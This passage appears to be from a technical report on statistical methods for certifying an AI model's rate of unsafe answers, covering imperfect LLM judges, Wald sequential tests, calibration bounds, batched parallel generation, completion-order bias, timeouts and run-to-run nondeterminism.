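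The coin-toss result applies to a difficult set of answers, all of which one judge had already flagged, the harmless ones by mistake. These judges may do much better on an ordinary stream of answers, most of which are plain refusals. Even a good judge can have a low share of truly harmful answers among its flags if the model rarely fails. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 3%, only 22% of flags would be correct if the model failed about 0.9% of the time, compared with 38% at a failure rate of 2% and 77% at 10%.

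The audit corrects reported attack success rates by multiplying them by this share. This correction works only for the mix of answers on which people measured the share, because the share changes with the failure rate even if the judge stays the same. The correction also leaves out unsafe answers the judge missed. Nobody labelled any unflagged answers, so StrongREJECT's TPR and FPR cannot be calculated from the audit.

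The variation between attacks and models is the more important finding for a sequential test. Suppose an evaluator calibrates the judge on plain requests, finds that it catches the usual 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones, and then runs the corrected test on answers to an attack. If the attack produces strange text and the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 28%, according to the rough formulas. If the judge still wrongly flags 3% but catches only 60% of unsafe answers, a model that fails 10% of the time will pass in 31% of runs. The evaluator couldn't detect either problem from the sequence of labels, because both cases look like a model with a somewhat different failure rate.

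A judge's accuracy also varies without any attack. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, compared 18 judges with human labels on 2,458 items. Each item asked whether a research report or a coding agent's record met one stated requirement. Each judge's score was the average of its accuracy on items that met the requirement and its accuracy on items that did not. The highest scores were 94.7% on the reports and 89.4% on the coding records. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88% on requirements about a coding agent's planning but 72% on those about its use of tools.

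An evaluator can calibrate the judge separately for each attack, model and type of request, but this takes many human labels. To estimate a TPR of about 90% to within ten points either way, the evaluator needs about 35 unsafe answers. If the model fails 2% of the time, people would have to label about 1,750 random answers to find them. Labelling only the flagged answers would take far fewer labels, but the evaluator would learn nothing about the unsafe answers that the judge misses.

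In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) make better use of scarce human labels by estimating the failure rate, TPR and FPR together and restricting TPR and FPR to ranges that are plausible given those labels. Another version does this separately for answers on which the judge was more or less confident, and it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. They accept some bias to reduce noise, so their method gives a better estimate of the failure rate but does not limit the error rate of a verdict.

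### Noisy but Valid

A fixed-sample test can allow for uncertainty about the judge. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) certify a model when there is strong evidence that its failure rate is below a limit, α. This α is what this report calls the unacceptable rate p1, not a false alarm rate. Their ζ is the accepted chance of certifying a model whose failure rate is not below α, which corresponds to this report's limit β on missed failures.

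The test needs a small calibration set and a much larger set. Each answer in the calibration set has both a human label and a judge label, while answers in the larger set have only judge labels. Suppose people label 440 random answers and find 40 unsafe and 400 safe. The judge flags 36 of the unsafe answers and 12 of the safe ones, so its estimated TPR is 90% and its estimated FPR is 3%. The judge then labels another 10,000 answers.

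With p1 at 10%, the formula for the flag rate gives an estimated limit of q1 = 11.7%. The evaluator can't certify the model just because fewer than 11.7% of the 10,000 answers have flags, since chance would put a model exactly at the limit below that line about half the time. The evaluator therefore lowers the threshold to

q1 − z × √[ q1(1 − q1)/n + p1² × TPR(1 − TPR)/a + (1 − p1)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/b ],

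where z is 1.645 for a β of 5%, n is the number of answers with only judge labels, and a and b are the numbers of unsafe and safe answers in the calibration set. The term with n allows for chance in the large sample. The terms with a and b allow for errors in the estimates of TPR and FPR.

If the evaluator knew TPR and FPR exactly, the threshold would be 11.2%, which corresponds to a failure rate of 9.4%. Including the uncertainty in both rates lowers the threshold to 10.1%, which corresponds to a failure rate of 8.2%. An unlimited number of judge labels would raise that failure rate only to 8.3%, because the uncertainty about the judge would remain. Most of this uncertainty comes from FPR, even though the calibration set has ten times as many safe answers as unsafe ones, because an error in FPR affects nearly every answer in the large sample.

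Feng and colleagues also work out when using the judge is better than ignoring it and testing the human labels directly. By their formula, the running example's judge makes it easier to certify a model with a true failure rate of 6% against a limit of 10%, but slightly harder to certify one with a true failure rate of 5%. The judge can hurt because this method uses the human labels only to measure the judge and discards their direct evidence about the model. For a limit of 2% and a true failure rate of 1%, a judge with a 90% TPR helps only if it flags fewer than about 0.45% of safe answers. Roughly, its false positive rate has to be smaller than the failure rate it is supposed to measure.

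The paper tests the method on two small classifiers of toxic comments and on answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, with Llama models as judges. Wrong certifications stayed within about 5%. The method certified more good models than human labels alone when the judge was accurate, but not when it was poor. It did much worse than the same test with the judge's true and false positive rates known exactly, a difference called the oracle gap. Prediction-powered inference, which corrects the judge's average using the human labels, also usually did better than the method. The paper still favors its own method because it shows how the judge errs, which helps in choosing a judge.

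The theorem limits wrong certifications to ζ plus an amount that shrinks as the samples grow, although the paper describes its error control as a finite-sample guarantee. That amount matters when the calibration set contains few unsafe answers. If it has only ten and the judge flags them all, the estimated TPR is 100% and its uncertainty term is zero, but a judge that misses one unsafe answer in five would still flag all ten 11% of the time. For such a judge, the threshold would be too high and would include no allowance for the error in TPR. Feng and colleagues say their approximation may not hold when failures are rare or calibration sets are tiny, and they suggest using exact binomial bounds in those cases. They also warn against using the same human labels to choose a judge and then calibrate it.

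### Sequential tests with an uncertain judge

Applying the *Noisy but Valid* threshold after every judge label would bring back the problem of repeated looks. Wald's test solves that problem but assumes known flag rates. Plugging the estimated TPR and FPR into it is not enough, because an error in either estimate biases the evidence from every later label in the same direction. Collecting more labels doesn't average out this bias and can make a wrong verdict more likely.

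One safe approach is to replace the estimates with bounds, fixed before the test starts. With the 440 calibration labels above, exact 95% intervals run from 76.3% to 97.2% for TPR and from 1.6% to 5.2% for FPR. To limit false alarms, the evaluator assumes the highest flag rate that an acceptable model could have, using both upper bounds:

0.052 + (0.972 − 0.052) × 0.02 = 7.0%.

To limit missed failures, the evaluator assumes the lowest flag rate that an unacceptable model could have, using both lower bounds:

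0.016 + (0.763 − 0.016) × 0.10 = 9.0%.

Wald's test then compares 7.0% with 9.0%. If the true TPR and FPR are 90% and 3%, the test needs about 330 answers on average for a model at the acceptable rate and 290 for one at the unacceptable rate. It would need 90 and 68 if the evaluator knew the judge's TPR and FPR exactly. The limit on each error rate also rises from 5% to about 10%, because each of the two bounds it depends on has a 2.5% chance of being wrong. Getting back to 5% requires wider intervals, stricter boundaries and more answers.

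A smaller calibration set can make the test impossible. If the judge flags 9 of 10 unsafe answers and 3 of 100 safe ones, the estimates are the same as with the larger set, but the bounds are much wider. An acceptable model could then have a flag rate as high as 10.3%, and an unacceptable one could have a rate as low as 6.1%. These ranges overlap, so no number of judge labels can separate the hypotheses with the required confidence.

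These bounds account for random variation in the calibration set, but not for a judge whose error rates change afterwards. They also treat the human labels as correct. In Peng and colleagues' data, two independent groups of annotators gave the same label to only 90.4% of items before a final review settled the differences. If people wrongly label 1% of safe answers unsafe, their labels can't be used to calibrate a judge for a test of failure rates near 0.1%.

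### Letting people check answers during the test

People can also label answers during the test. The useful step that takes the least human work is to have a person check every flag before it counts. This removes false positives, as long as the person is right, and the test in the running example then compares rates of 1.8% and 9%. It needs about 58 answers at the acceptable rate and 35 at the unacceptable one, of which a person checks three or four. For failure rates of 0.01% and 0.1%, checking flags reduces the average number of answers needed at the acceptable rate from 255,000 to about 4,400, with about 130 checks.

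If the evaluator counts only confirmed flags and bets against p ≤ 2%, an unsafe verdict no longer depends on the judge's error rates. Confirmed flags can only undercount the unsafe answers, so they can't raise the false alarm rate. A safe verdict still depends on how many unsafe answers the judge misses, and checking the flags can't show that number.

To account for the unsafe answers the judge misses, people can also check a random tenth of the unflagged answers and count each unsafe one as ten failures. The average count then equals the failure rate, whatever errors the judge makes and even if they change during the test. The evaluator can bet against p ≥ 10% on these counts, but must keep λ at or below about 0.10, because a count of ten would otherwise make the wealth negative. If the model never fails, the wealth takes about 300 answers to reach 20. If the judge flags 3% of those answers,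 people label nearly 40 of the 300. Labelling every answer and betting everything each time would take only 29 labels. An uncalibrated judge therefore saves no human labels when the aim is to show that a very good model is safe.

Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, ask which items people should label so that such a bet grows fastest. Their method, SOLD, decides whether an updated model is more accurate than the old one, less accurate, or the same within a tolerance. The judge first predicts the result for every prompt in a fixed pool. SOLD then draws one prompt at a time for a person to label, and prompts can have different chances of selection. Each label gives an estimate of the change in accuracy:

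Z = average prediction + (label − prediction) / r,

where r is the prompt's chance of selection relative to uniform sampling. This is the same kind of correction that Hsu and Shekhar use to estimate a benchmark score, so poor predictions from the judge don't bias it.

SOLD bets on these estimates in four one-sided tests of whether the change lies above or below each end of the tolerance range. Each test rejects when its wealth reaches 2/α, which keeps the chance of a wrong decision at or below α no matter when labelling stops. After each label, the method updates the selection probabilities and bet sizes using only the labels collected so far.

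Neyman allocation, the usual way to choose the chances of selection, minimizes the variance of the estimate. It seldom selects prompts on which the judge is confident, since their labels will probably agree with the judge. But if a label disagreed, the difference would be divided by a small r, so the bets have to stay small, as with Hsu and Shekhar's rarely chosen questions, even if no such disagreement ever occurs. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, raising the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 99.9% therefore increased the number of labels this method required.

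SOLD instead selects each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far its label could fall below the judge's prediction. In simulations and on two sets of real answers, it needed fewer labels than the other methods. Its advantage was largest on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues test accuracy, but the same reasoning applies to a pool of answers from one model, where the label is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. To show that few of the answers are unsafe, people have to keep labelling answers that look safe rather than concentrate on the doubtful ones, because an unsafe answer that the judge was sure was safe weakens the evidence most. When the aim is to show that the model fails too often, labels on suspicious answers are worth more, because the evidence is then weakened most by a safe answer that the judge was sure was unsafe.

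A SOLD-style test would give a verdict on the pool, not on the model's failure rate. If the evaluator drew 10,000 answers from a model that fails 10% of the time, the share of unsafe answers in the pool would typically differ from 10% by about 0.3 points, which is small compared with a gap of 8 points between p0 and p1. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the typical difference would be about 0.03 points, a third of the rate, and the test would need a further allowance for it. The judge also has to assess the whole pool before labelling starts, so stopping early reduces human labelling but not the number of model answers or judge calls. According to Zhou and colleagues, a 2025 method by Park and colleagues comes closer to a safety verdict. It uses a judge to help test whether a single model's risk is below a threshold, but it takes the prompts for human labelling in random order.

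## What changes when answers are generated and graded in parallel?

Wald's test adds one label at a time, but evaluators rarely wait for one answer before sending the next request. Servers finish a set of requests faster when they handle them together. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of medical agents, four requests took 8.3 seconds together and 21.9 seconds one after another. If each agent run lasted an hour, a test that needed 55 runs in sequence would take more than two days.

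Generating answers in parallel produces more of them than the test needs. In the running example, with an acceptable failure rate of 2%, an unacceptable rate of 10% and error limits of 5%, the test needs 55 answers on average to reach a verdict on a model at the acceptable rate. An evaluator who keeps 20 requests in progress, replacing each one as it finishes, has 19 unfinished requests when the test stops and pays for about 74 in total.

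### Checking the sum after complete batches

The evaluator can instead send 20 requests at once and compare the sum with the boundaries only after all 20 answers arrive. Wald's error bound still holds because it doesn't depend on how often the evaluator checks the sum.

With batches of 20, the stopping points follow a simple pattern for the first 1,000 answers. After j batches, the verdict is unsafe if at least j + 2 answers have been unsafe, and safe if at most j − 2 have. Three unsafe answers in the first batch therefore end the test, and the earliest safe verdict comes after 40 answers. Exact calculation gives these results:

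| Answers between checks | False alarms at 2% | Missed failures at 10% | Average answers at 2% | Average answers at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 4.9% | 55 | 38 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 3.2% | 64 | 51 |
| 40 | 1.3% | 2.6% | 73 | 65 |

Larger batches lead to fewer errors because the sum can go well past a boundary before the next check. They require more answers but much less waiting. With batches of 20, a model at 2% gets its verdict after an average of 3.2 rounds. The fixed-sample test takes a single round of 89 answers.

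### Group-sequential tests

Clinical trials usually check their data in groups too, with thresholds that allow for a planned number of looks. Pocock's method, which Arviv and colleagues use for benchmarks, sets the same threshold at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed an alternative in 1979 that starts with a very high threshold and lowers it as data accumulate. For five equally spaced looks and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the test statistic has to reach these values:

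| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

Pocock's method stops sooner when the effect is large. The O'Brien–Fleming method seldom stops at the first look, but its last threshold is close to the 1.96 used in an ordinary test, so early looks reduce its power only slightly.

Both methods require the evaluator to fix the number and spacing of the looks. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets relaxed this requirement with alpha spending, in which the evaluator fixes a curve that sets how much of the false alarm limit the test may use by each stage. Suppose the plan is for 100 answers and the false alarm limit α is 5%. By the 20th answer, a Pocock-style curve allows a false alarm probability of 1.5%, and an O'Brien–Fleming-style curve allows about 0.001%. A model at the acceptable 2% rate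 gives three or more unsafe answers out of 20 in 0.7% of runs, so three are enough to stop under the first curve, while the second requires six.

Alpha spending suits evaluators whose batches vary in size, as long as the timing of the checks doesn't depend on the results. It also works with a fixed budget and a single threshold, p0. But the spending curve limits only false alarms, so the evaluator also has to plan for enough answers to limit missed failures. Wald's test with batch checks is simpler for an evaluator who can specify both p0 and p1 and doesn't need a fixed maximum number of answers.

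### The reading rule has to come first

Two valid rules can give opposite verdicts on the same answers. Suppose that of 80 answers, only the first and fourth are unsafe. An evaluator who reads the labels one by one reaches a verdict of unsafe at the fourth answer, when the sum is 3.05. An evaluator who checks the sum after every 20 answers gets 1.69, −0.02, −1.72 and −3.42, and reaches a verdict of safe at the 80th answer.

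Each rule keeps its error limits if the evaluator commits to it before sampling. Even if the evaluator chooses between the rules afterwards, the risk of passing a clearly bad model is limited. By Ville's inequality, the sum for a model that fails 10% of the time has at most a 5.3% chance of reaching the safe boundary, however long sampling continues.

The harm occurs when a model's failure rate is in the indifference zone. A model with a 5% failure rate gets a safe verdict in 54% of runs when the evaluator reads one answer at a time and stops at the first boundary. If a developer could ignore an unsafe verdict and keep sampling until the sum reached the lower boundary, that model would be certain to pass eventually, so the verdict would depend on who chose when to stop.

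### The first answers back are not a random sample

Parallel requests finish out of order, and the order may depend on whether the answers are safe. Suppose the evaluator sends 50 requests at once and five answers are unsafe. Those five contain detailed instructions, which take longer to write than a refusal, so the first 35 answers to return are all short refusals. If the evaluator adds labels as they arrive, the sum reaches −2.98 at the 35th label and the verdict is safe. The sum for all 50 answers would be 4.22, far above the boundary for an unsafe verdict.

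If the evaluator had read the answers in the order the requests were sent, all five unsafe ones would have landed among the last 15 by chance only 0.14% of the time. In the extreme case where every refusal finishes before every unsafe answer, a model that fails 10% of the time would pass almost every time the evaluator sent 50 requests at once.

The bias can also run the other way. Some models reason at length before they refuse, so their unsafe answers may come back first. If unsafe answers always came back first in a batch of 50, a model at the acceptable 2% rate would get a false alarm in at least 26% of runs. Stricter boundaries do not correct either bias. Wald's bound and Ville's inequality both assume that the next label has the stated failure rate whatever the earlier labels were, but fast answers may have a different failure rate from slow ones.

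One way to keep completion order from affecting the test is to number the requests before sending them and read the labels in that order, holding any answer that returns early until all lower-numbered answers are in. This restores the sequence that Wald's test assumes and lets the test stop partway through a batch, but one slow answer delays all the answers after it. Another way is to wait for complete batches and add up their totals, so that the order within a batch doesn't matter. I expect most teams would find batching easier to get right.

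Refusals can still come back first from a queue of 50 requests, even if the prompts are shuffled. AISI asks users of its optstop package to present tasks in random order for a different reason, which is to keep early estimates from depending on which tasks came first in the queue.

### Timeouts and errors

Both remedies need a rule for requests that never finish. Suppose half of a model's unsafe answers exceed the time limit and none of its safe ones do. If the evaluator drops the unfinished requests, a model that answers unsafely 10% of the time appears to do so 5.3% of the time and passes in about half of runs. Retrying until an answer arrives gives the same 5.3%, because each retry also discards answers that exceed the limit.

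Counting every unfinished request as unsafe avoids this, but connection problems can then make a good model fail the test. If 3% of requests don't finish for reasons unrelated to the answer, a model with a 2% failure rate appears to fail 4.9% of the time, and the test returns an unsafe verdict in nearly half of runs.

The rule for counting unfinished responses had a large effect in a safety audit by Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They gave 1,200 harmful requests to VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, at temperature zero. It never finished reasoning in 435 cases, usually because it was repeating itself. Of the 765 responses that included an answer, 140 (18.3%) were unsafe. The failure rate would be 11.7% if the unfinished responses were counted as safe and 47.9% if they were counted as unsafe. Latif and colleagues warn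 that a missing answer is not a refusal, but a script they used for regrading recorded a safe label whenever a call to the judge failed.

An evaluator can safely resend a request if it failed before the model began to answer. For the remaining gaps, a cautious approach is to keep two sums, one that counts missing labels as safe and one that counts them as unsafe. The verdict is unsafe only if the first sum reaches the upper boundary, and safe only if the second reaches the lower one. The error limits then hold, to within the 5.3% cap, whatever the missing answers contained. With many gaps, the evidence may be too incomplete for the test ever to reach a verdict.

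### Results that arrive after the verdict

When a clinical trial stops early, some patients have been treated but their responses are not yet known. Statisticians call the late data overrunning. In a 1992 paper, John Whitehead proposed replacing the interim analysis that stopped the trial with an analysis of all the data, including the late responses. A result that was significant when the trial stopped may not be significant in the new analysis.

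*Group Sequential Tests for Delayed Responses* (2013), by Lisa Hampson and Christopher Jennison, presents tests that account for the delay. Crossing the first boundary only ends recruitment. The analyst then waits for the outstanding responses and compares the full data with a second threshold, fixed in advance so that the two steps together stay within the error limits. Hampson and Jennison also found that long delays remove much of the benefit of stopping early.

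Suppose an evaluator reads the labels for a batch of 20 answers in order, and answers 1 and 4 are again the only unsafe ones. The test reaches an unsafe verdict at the fourth answer. If the rule is that the first crossing decides, the 16 safe answers that follow do not change the verdict, but the evaluator should still publish their labels.

Alternatively, the evaluator can stop sending requests when the sum crosses a boundary and wait for the outstanding answers. If the sum is past a boundary once they are all in, the evaluator announces a verdict. Otherwise, sampling resumes. Here the sum has fallen back to 1.69, so the test continues. Wald's bound covers this version too, because each verdict requires a sum past its boundary. The bound does not cover an evaluator who withdraws the unsafe verdict at 1.69 and calls the model safe.

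### Two systems in use

AISI's open-source evaluation framework, Inspect, lets users write their own stopping rules. According to AISI's *Early Stopping*, the framework calls one function before each sample runs, which can skip the sample, and another when a sample finishes, which receives its scores. A rule that adds each score to Wald's sum inside the second function would therefore add them in the order the samples finish. The documentation doesn't specify what order to read answers in or how to handle samples that are already running when the rule calls for a stop.

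Users of Inspect can write a stopping rule that reads scores in a fixed order and skips all new samples after a verdict. Inspect passes the full list of samples and the number of repetitions to the rule at the start, so the rule can set the order then. It can store each score as it arrives and add it to the sum only when its turn comes. Inspect's log records which samples the rule skipped, so a reader can check the decision.

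Fishtest, which tests changes to the chess program Stockfish, has long run sequential tests on many machines at once. Volunteers' computers play games between the old and new versions and upload the results. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes a generalised form of Wald's test that replaces unknown quantities, such as the draw rate, with their best-fitting values. Its error rates only approximate those of Wald's test, but the approximation improves as the error limits approach zero.

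Two of Fishtest's practices would carry over to safety tests. First, it scores games in pairs, with five possible results per pair, because two games from the same opening are related. Pairing also takes fewer games to reach a verdict than scoring each game separately. Second, it uses a chi-squared test to find machines whose results differ from the rest by more than chance would explain. A safety evaluator could compare flag rates between servers in the same way.

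### When other requests change the answer

Temperature zero removes the random draw of tokens, but a model on a busy server can still give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software picks the order according to the shape of the batch. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digit can alter which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token. Servers also regroup requests while generating text, so the arithmetic for one user's request can depend on who else is using the server, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out.

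Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, measured how often this changes a grade. Qwen3 4B, a small open model, answered 3,380 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming at temperature zero on one graphics card. Sending the same questions in a different order changed the text of 29% of the answers and the right-or-wrong grade of 1.72%. Accuracy moved by only 0.22 percentage points, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled out.

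Most of the changed grades were on long mathematical solutions, where one different token has many chances to alter the result. On multiple-choice questions with short answers, the standard server features that Rane tested changed at most 0.41% of grades. Plain refusals may be similarly stable, though Rane did not grade safety. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, other traffic made the answers to four of twelve test cases vary at temperature zero. In the case the paper describes in detail, the wording varied but all the answers recommended the same action.

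Latif and colleagues found larger changes in safety labels. They ran four versions of VibeThinker-3B twice on the same 200 harmful requests at temperature zero. One version gave 20 unsafe responses in the first run and 11 in the second, and the ranking of the versions changed. The judge read each saved response five times and gave nearly 99% of them the same label every time, so it probably did not cause the changes. At most one response in 100 was identical between runs, though the texts typically matched for the first 400 to 500 characters. Latif and colleagues consider this consistent with batching but did not test it directly. The model reasons at length, which would fit Rane's finding about long answers.

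These changes do little harm to Wald's test if every answer comes from a new random prompt and the failure rate is meant to describe the server under normal load. They matter more when two evaluators rerun the same prompts and expect the same verdict. Changing one label from safe to unsafe moves the sum by 1.69, more than half the distance from zero to a boundary. If safety labels changed as often as Rane's grades did, nearly half of all 35-answer runs would contain at least one changed label.

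An evaluator who controls the server can switch to batch-invariant software, which adds numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. In Rane's experiment, this made every text identical across restarts and reorderings and slowed generation by about 4%. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports a similar result for the larger Gemma 4 31B. Without batch-invariant software, concurrent requests changed the text on 58 of 70 prompts and the label on five. With it, all 350 outputs matched those from one-at-a-time runs, but the concurrent run took 18% longer.

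Identical outputs are useful for an audit, but thirty-five copies of one temperature-zero answer provide no more evidence about how often a model fails than one copy does. To estimate a failure rate on a single prompt, the evaluator has to sample at the temperature that users will get, with a different random seed for each request. The rounding differences then shift the token probabilities only slightly, and the draws remain independent.

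### Caches and shared servers

A cache can break this independence if it stores finished answers. A prefix cache stores only the server's calculations for the prompt and reuses them for the next request, so the model still writes a new answer. Rane found that prefix caching changed 1.62% of grades, no more than reordering did, and none with batch-invariant software. A response cache stores the finished answer and returns it again. If every answer came back twice and the evaluator counted both copies, the false alarm rate in the running example would rise from 3.0% to 11%, and the rate of missed failures from 4.9% to 19%.

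Parallel answers can also share a fault or a change in the service. If a provider's safety filter fails for a minute, it affects every request in a batch sent during that minute. The medical-document study found that Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same label in all five runs on any one day, but the label for one or two of the 70 prompts changed the next day, although the model name stayed the same. Scale, a company that evaluates AI agents for businesses, reports on its blog that scores from LLM judges changed by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next. It attributes this to batching in models that route each request to specialised components, but it acknowledges that providers also keep changing their models, and its figures can't separate the two causes.

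A sequential test that runs over several days may therefore mix several failure rates. As with varied prompts, the error limits still apply if the rate stays at or below p0, or stays at or above p1, for the whole test. Otherwise the verdict depends on when the evaluator sampled. Running the batches at different times and reporting each batch's failure count would at least reveal a large shift in the rate.

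### Grading many answers in one prompt

Judges can work in parallel too, and some evaluators save money by putting many answers into one judge prompt. The judge then labels each answer after reading all the others and labeling the earlier ones. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested how this affects the labels. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged 2,000 social-media comments for harm and 2,000 short student answers for correctness, in random groups of 25. Regrouping the items changed 11% to 22% of these models' decisions, and 6% to 15% of decisions for four larger models.

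The usual accuracy measure hardly changed, so a check against human labels could miss the problem. Taking the majority label from fifteen different groupings did not remove it, as that label still differed from the one an item got on its own in 8.4% to 17.8% of cases. Xie and Alanwar also replaced the judge's earlier labels with those from another group, which alone changed 7% to 23% of decisions.

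A sequential test can't treat labels from one judge prompt as independent, or apply true and false positive rates measured on single answers to grouped ones. Xie and Alanwar recommend putting one ambiguous item in each prompt and using a prefix cache so that the repeated instructions aren't processed in full each time. Safety evaluators seldom know beforehand which answers are ambiguous, so they should probably grade every answer in its own prompt.

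### A procedure for a parallel test

The following procedure runs Wald's test in batches of 20 with the rates and limits of the running example. It assumes that the judge's errors are negligible. If they aren't, the evaluator should replace the two failure rates with the corresponding flag rates and recalculate the stopping points.

1. Write down the two failure rates, the error limits, the source of the prompts, the model settings and the judge's instructions. Set a maximum number of batches and decide what happens if the test reaches it.
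2. Draw the prompts at random and number the requests before sending any. Give each request its own random seed, and turn off response caching.
3. Set a time limit and a length limit. Decide which errors allow a retry and how to label a response that is cut off, blocked by a filter or impossible for the judge to grade.
4. Send 20 requests and wait until every one has an answer or has reached a limit. Grade each answer in a separate call to the judge.
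5. Add up the unsafe answers so far. After j batches, stop with the verdict unsafe if there are at least j + 2, or safe if there are at most j − 2. Otherwise send the next batch.
6. Publish the verdict with the counts for each batch, including retries, timeouts and missing labels.

The evaluator waits for each batch to finish, so no requests are outstanding when the test stops. A model that gives only safe answers passes after two batches, 40 answers in total, which is five more than it would need if the evaluator read them one at a time.
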